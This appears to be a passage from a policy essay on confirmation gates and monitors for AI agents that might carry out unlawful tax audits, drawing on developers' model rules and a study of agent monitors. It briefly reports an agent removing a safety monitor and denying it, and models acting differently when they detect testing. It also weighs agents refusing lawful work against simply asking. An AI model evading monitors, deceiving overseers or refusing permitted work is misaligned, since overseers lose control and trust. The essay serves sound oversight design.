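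At a gate, the agent would also tell the confirmer that the order may be illegal and why. By contrast, Anthropic's testers saw a dangerous command presented like all the harmless ones before it, and Yan described each action neutrally. The warning should help a good deal with plain inattention, provided the agent doesn't attach the same one to everything.

The confirmer would also have more to lose than a paid tester. In the nurses' case, this led to more checking until the ward got busy. American wiretap requests were also checked less once the Attorney General's assistant began approving them on his behalf. This is the best available evidence of how real officials behave, and it suggests that approvals soon become routine even when officials have a legal duty to sign them.

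An agency could learn more by adapting Anthropic's method. An inspector general could slip a few invented orders with obvious legal defects into the queries that reach senior officials, and intercept any confirmation before the agent acted on it. Half the officials would sign their names and half would only press a button. The inspector general could then count how many in each group asked a question before approving. If equally few did in both groups, the signature would provide evidence for later without making officials more careful when they approve orders.

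Careful reading helps mainly when the confirmer has no stake in the order, and the experiments on AI supervision leave out motive. Anthropic's testers had no wish to run a destructive command and let it through because they weren't looking. The deputy head may want the audits very much, and would read the agent's query closely to write a reply that satisfies it.

Even a confirmer with no stake in the order can lose the ability to judge it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI systems wears down the attention and expertise that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on decades of automation research and reports no new experiment. They point out that people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and that seeing the system's view first makes them more likely to agree with it. Under a confirmation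 requirement, this deference could have the opposite effect from the one critics fear, since a nervous official might drop a lawful audit because the agent sounded worried.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend training, rotating supervisors, and making sure they keep practising the underlying work. An agency that has already replaced most of its auditors will find it difficult to keep supervisors in practice. The nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study knew the drug and had colleagues to ask. In ten years, the head of the tax agency might read the agent's query carefully but have nobody left on staff who has ever audited a charity.

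## When an AI should ask, whom it should believe and what it should record

Before the head of the agency can read a query about the charities, the agent has to notice a problem and stop. Whether it does depends partly on the rules its developer trained it to follow and partly on the rules the agency adds.

### What developers tell their models to do

In the October 2025 edition of its published rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to ask for confirmation before a costly step if the instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants, if the user may have made a mistake, or if it is unclear where the instruction came from. All of these tests are about whether the user really wants the step taken. The deputy head does want the audits, so the agent would have no reason under these rules to ask.

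More relevant parts of that edition say that models should work within applicable law and that OpenAI will not let anyone use them for persecution or mass surveillance. A model may also push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, but it should respect the user's final decision unless the request crosses one of OpenAI's firm limits. This is like German remonstration without the second step. The agent would tell the deputy head about its doubt, and the deputy head would decide whether the doubt mattered.

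OpenAI published the latest edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. The new edition has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), another is care, which includes considering the circumstances of the people a model's work affects. Here, those people would be the charities.

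The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec seems to change little in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that it keeps the same firm limits as an earlier edition and much the same ranking of whose instructions count. On his reading, a model should warn people that they are making a mistake and then let them make it. OpenAI has also added a note that models should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly.

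OpenAI defends this approach with an argument the Pentagon would recognise. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone who uses them. This is a weaker reason for a model to stay silent about the law, because an agent that asks whether an audit is legal is applying the legislature's rule, not OpenAI's.

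Anthropic's rules for Claude, which it calls a constitution, lean further towards refusal. Fortune (2026) reports that they include hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Another forbids helping anyone to seize extreme and illegitimate power over a society. Forty politically motivated audits fall well short of that, so Claude would have to use its judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that abuses of power have always needed, and compares its refusal to that of a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it can raise concerns, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part.

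Going by these documents, Claude would be more likely than a GPT model to refuse the audits if the deputy head replied only that the order stands. The models' actual behaviour may differ. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft that Microsoft wants to use from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model trained this way should be good at waiting for a signature. But somebody also has to tell it whose control comes first, because a rule of human control gives little guidance when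 two humans disagree, for example when the deputy head wants the audits and the inspector general has not approved them.

An agency that bought models from all three companies could therefore get three different responses to the same list. If it wants the models to respond the same way, it will have to write its own confirmation requirement and check that each model follows it.

### Testing an agent before it gets the job

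OpenAI checks its models against the Spec with a large set of test prompts. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts, and at least one researcher reviewed each by hand. Another model then grades the answers using a short note on what a good answer must do.

A tax agency could build a similar test from sample orders. The most useful items would be pairs of orders that differ in one fact. In one version, the deputy head wants audits of forty charities that filed late. In the other, the charities have nothing in common except that they criticised the government. Testers would record whether the agent complied, asked or refused. They would count unnecessary queries as errors, along with missed ones, so that an agent couldn't get the best score by asking about everything.

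The 2025 *Nature* study of delegation found that language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than people did. The dishonesty was obvious without legal training, so a model may recognise a problem and still do the work.

Software can catch a breach more easily when it has a clear rule to check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate program that monitored AI agents at work. At 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction the user had set, the monitor caught 89.2% of the breaches. When allowed to block actions, it cut the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed from 43.3% to 5.0% and only slightly hindered that agent's legitimate work.

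But the restrictions in that test were rules like "summary totals only", and the monitor could check them against its own log of what the agent had done. Under the law on political audits, whether an order is lawful depends on why somebody chose the charities, and perhaps only the deputy head knows the reason. An agency should therefore expect its agents to miss more unlawful orders than the monitor did.

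Some models also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if a task looks like a simulation, but a model may not follow this instruction. The inspector general could get a more accurate result by mixing a few invented orders into the agent's daily work.

### When to ask

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that classifies an action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It keeps "unknown" separate so that missing evidence does not count as proof that an action is allowed or forbidden. In their test, the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns. A confirmation gate would refuse the violations but ask about the unknowns.

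Suppose the law requires the inspector general's confirmation for any audit that did not come from the agency's ordinary selection system. The agent might then respond as follows.

| What the agent knows | What it does |
|---|---|
| A published rule picked the charities because they filed late | Opens the audits |
| The deputy head typed in the names and gave no source | Asks for the source and reasons, then sends the reply to the inspector general |
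| Most of the names belong to critics of the government, and nobody has given another reason | Does the same, and points out the pattern |
| The deputy head writes that the charities are on the list because they criticised the government | Refuses |
| A White House aide asked for the audits | Refuses and sends the exchange to the inspector general |

A fixed trigger handles the second row. Any hand-typed list sets off the query, whatever the agent thinks of it. An investigator can easily audit this trigger by counting the typed lists and checking that each one has a query attached. But officials who know about the trigger can easily avoid it. The deputy head, for example, could write a selection rule that picks the same forty charities.

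The agent has to use its own judgement in cases like that one. An agency could tell it to ask whenever it puts the chance of illegality above, say, one in five. But the next version of the model may give a different figure for the same order, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agent should have asked. Using both a rule and the agent's judgement as triggers makes sense, because an official who wants to avoid confirmation then has to get past both.

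Neither works if the agent looks at one charity at a time. Hossain and colleagues call the general problem a cumulative authorisation failure, in which each step is permitted but the steps together do something forbidden. In their example, a user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The last request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

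Their monitor catches this by tracking which data went into each file. At the tax agency, a similar log would show that forty separate requests for single audits all came from one spreadsheet on the deputy head's computer. The system could then treat them as one order and send one query, even if forty copies of the agent had received them. OpenAI's rules would also help, since they require any agent that delegates work to hold the other agents to the same limits.

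The threshold also has to stay high enough for people to read the queries they receive. OpenAI warns in its 2025 rules that asking about trivial steps can teach users to confirm everything automatically, and studies of people supervising AI agents have found that this happens. If the inspector general can read ten queries a day properly and the agents send thirty, the agency should hire more readers or drop the triggers that rarely reveal a problem.

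### How to word the doubt

Hossain and colleagues also tested different ways to present a request for approval. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's restrictions. They split the volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
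|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts into a clear statement also seems to have helped, but with groups this small the difference between the last two screens could be chance. The clearer screen did not help with the hardest cases, in which the breach depended on a chain of steps. The volunteers approved seven of 30 such actions with each screen.

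A short query about the charities would be "Open 40 audits, as the deputy head requested". A better one would quote the order and the legal limit it might break, and list the charities by name. The AI would then state together, in a sentence or two, that the deputy head typed in these names on Monday, that 31 of the 40 charities signed a public letter against the budget, and that the agency has no data match or tip about any of them. Each statement would link to its source document so that the inspector general could check it.

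The monitor's screen described the effect of an action without calling it a violation, which left the judgement to the reader. An agent at a gate must also name the legal problem, because an inspector general with 30 queries to read may not see why a letter about the budget matters. It should probably stop there. Calling the audits "87% likely to be unlawful" would sound more certain than it is, and a nervous reader might defer to the number.

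How the agent words its question to the deputy head also matters. OpenAI gives the example of a company web page that tells a model to switch off security checks. The model should point out the danger and ask the user to confirm that it should follow the instructions. That works for a user who may not have read the page, but the deputy head knows what is on the list and would just say yes.

An open question, such as who compiled the list and why each charity is on it, takes more work to answer falsely than a yes-or-no question. The agent should not say which answers would satisfy it. If it says that a data match would resolve its doubt, a dishonest deputy head will reply that there was one. The agent should check the agency's own records for the match before passing the reply on.

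### Whose answer counts

Suppose the deputy head replies by pasting in an email from the agency head approving the audits. Under OpenAI's rules, quoted text, attachments and web pages carry no authority of their own, so the email is only evidence that the head may have approved. Anthropic gives Claude a similar rule for messages between AI agents. If an agent without the power to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved.

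The agent should therefore contact the confirmer itself, using the address in the agency's directory, not one supplied by the deputy head. A telephone call would be weak proof, since AI can now imitate voices well. A signature made with a government smart card and PIN is better, but it shows only that the signer had the confirmer's card and PIN. An assistant may have borrowed both, much as an assistant once arranged for the Attorney General's initials to go on a wiretap memo.

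Besides knowing who signed, the agent has to know that this person holds the office today and that the law gives the office power over this kind of audit. It could check both in an official register of appointments and powers, provided that neither the deputy head nor the head of the agency can edit it. If the register is out of date, the agent should wait instead of taking anyone's word.

The signature must also apply to the order the agent will carry out. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact action and checking again if the details change. If the inspector general approves audits of 12 charities with suspicious accounts and the deputy head then adds five names, the agent would need a new approval for those five.

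### Silence and emergencies

The person asked to confirm an order may never reply. The 2025 Model Spec requires a time limit on every task that an agent carries out on its own. When the limit expires, the agent stops until someone confirms a new limit. An agency could likewise rule that silence never counts as approval of a doubtful order, as Austrian law does for human officials.

However, an inspector general could then stop a lawful audit by ignoring the agent's query. Under a fair rule, the query would go to a named stand-in after a few working days, and the inspector general's annual report would include every unanswered query. The agent could continue its other audits while it waited.

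Sometimes the doubt will arise halfway through a task. The agent may have sent letters to 12 charities before it finds the public letter against the budget. It should then hold the other 28 and say in its query that 12 have already gone out. The confirmer should decide separately whether to withdraw those 12.

An agent limited to reversible steps in an emergency must still decide whether there is one. OpenAI tells its models not to reinterpret higher-ranking rules even if a message claims that thousands of people will die. The tax agency's rules could be just as strict about a claim that the charities are moving their money abroad. The agent would need evidence of a transfer, or confirmation from a duty official who did not help draw up the list.

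OpenAI also lists precautions for steps that are hard to reverse, such as backing up data and running a trial first. But Mowshowitz reports that in the 2026 edition OpenAI moved this part of the Spec from the rules nobody can override to those a user can explicitly set aside. He mentions consulting an AI model, whose answer was that the change made no practical difference. An agency should still put the precautions in its own standing instructions to the agent, which rank above those of an individual user such as the deputy head.

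### Who keeps the record

According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. If an agent can do that, its own account can't be the only record. Hossain and colleagues used separate software to log what an agent did, and their monitor never relied on the agent's own account. A tax agency would need the same separation, with a copy of the log going straight to a server that the agency does not control.

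The log should include the original order, the query, the reply, the signer's identity and every step the agent took. It should also include the documents the agent had seen when it decided whether to ask. An investigator could then give the same documents to another model, or to a tax lawyer, and find out whether they would have asked.

The agent's reasoning is harder to preserve. Some OpenAI models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Under the 2025 Model Spec, developers and users see at most a summary, partly for commercial reasons. A government could demand access in its contract, but the evidence and the agent's actions are a safer basis for an investigation than the model's own explanation.

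The inspector general should automatically get a copy of every query, including those about orders that the deputy head later dropped. This has to be automatic because OpenAI does not want its models to act as law enforcers or blow the whistle on their own initiative. If Congress requires the copies, the agent is following an instruction when it sends one, and does not have to decide whether the deputy head deserves reporting.

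The charities would normally never see the record. To fix this, the agency could tell each one, a year after its audit closes, that an official had picked it by hand, and give the stated reason. It could leave out the name of anyone who gave it a tip. This would take little work, because hand-picked audits should be rare. A deputy head would also have to give a defensible reason, knowing that the charity would read it.

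### Orders no signature can unlock

Some orders should stay blocked even if the inspector general approves them. One is a White House request to audit a named taxpayer, because making such a request is already a crime. Another is an order to punish charities for their opinions, once somebody has admitted that this is the purpose.

The list of orders that need confirmation must also include changes to the confirmation process, which should require the same outside approval as the most sensitive audits. Otherwise, an official could order the agent to stop asking, delete the log or accept another person's signature, and every other rule would depend on that official's honesty. OpenAI's new rule against getting around prohibitions indirectly supports this, because an agent that may not open an audit itself should not write a program that opens it.

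Developers' own limits may block other orders too. OpenAI applies its ban on persecution and mass surveillance to every use of its models, but it does not define those terms closely enough to settle whether forty tax audits of critics would be persecution or only an abuse of power. An agency would do better to have its own short list, set in statute, of orders the agent must refuse, written in terms the agent can apply to the facts it has. A long list would have the same problem as refusing every doubtful order, because the agent would block lawful work and nobody could overrule it.

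### An illustration with assumed numbers

How much a gate achieves depends on what happens at each stage. Suppose officials give N unlawful orders in a year. The AI agents query a share s of them. Officials withdraw a share d of the queried orders when they have to explain themselves, and confirmers reject a share q of those that remain. The number that the agents carry out is then

N[(1 − s) + s(1 − d)(1 − q)]

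The first term in the square brackets covers the orders that the agents never question. The second covers those they question but carry out once someone signs a confirmation.

The figures below are invented to show how the formula works. The agents query 80% of 250 unlawful orders, which makes 200 queries. At a weak gate, officials withdraw 10% of the queried orders and confirmers reject 10% of the rest. At a strong gate, officials withdraw 50% and confirmers reject 40% of the rest.

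| Rule | Never queried | Withdrawn | Rejected | Confirmed | Carried out in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate compliance | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Weak gate | 50 | 20 | 18 | 162 | 212 |
| Strong gate | 50 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 110 |
| Refusing every queried order | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Refusal stops more unlawful orders than any other option, but it also blocks every lawful order that the agents query. If they query 500 lawful orders a year, the agency loses all 500. A gate only delays these orders, except for those that confirmers or cautious officials drop. If a tenth are dropped, the agency loses 50.

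A better detector does little for a weak gate. If the agents queried all 250 unlawful orders, a weak gate would still let through about 203, while a strong gate whose agents noticed only half would let through about 163. An agency with a weak gate should therefore pay for a more independent confirmer before a more capable model.

Experiments leave q very uncertain. Anthropic's testers stopped about 14% of dangerous commands, while the volunteers who had the clearest screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues denied about 76% of unsafe actions. Neither group were officials whose careers depended on the answer. There is even less evidence about d, which depends on whether officials expect anyone to see the signature and punish them for it.

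The table also assumes that a gate doesn't change how many unlawful orders officials give. If laundering works, that number will rise, because an official who would never have risked ordering the audits alone may do so once someone else's signature offers protection. The weak gate lets through about 85% of unlawful orders, so if their number rises by about 18%, from 250 to 295, the agents carry out 250 again and the benefit is gone. The strong gate lets through 44%, so its benefit lasts until the number has risen by about 127%, to roughly 568.

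That margin shrinks if officials get the withdrawn orders carried out another way. Suppose they telephone half of the 100 orders withdrawn at the strong gate to human auditors, who carry them out. The total rises from 110 to 160, and an increase of about 56% in unlawful orders would then cancel the benefit.
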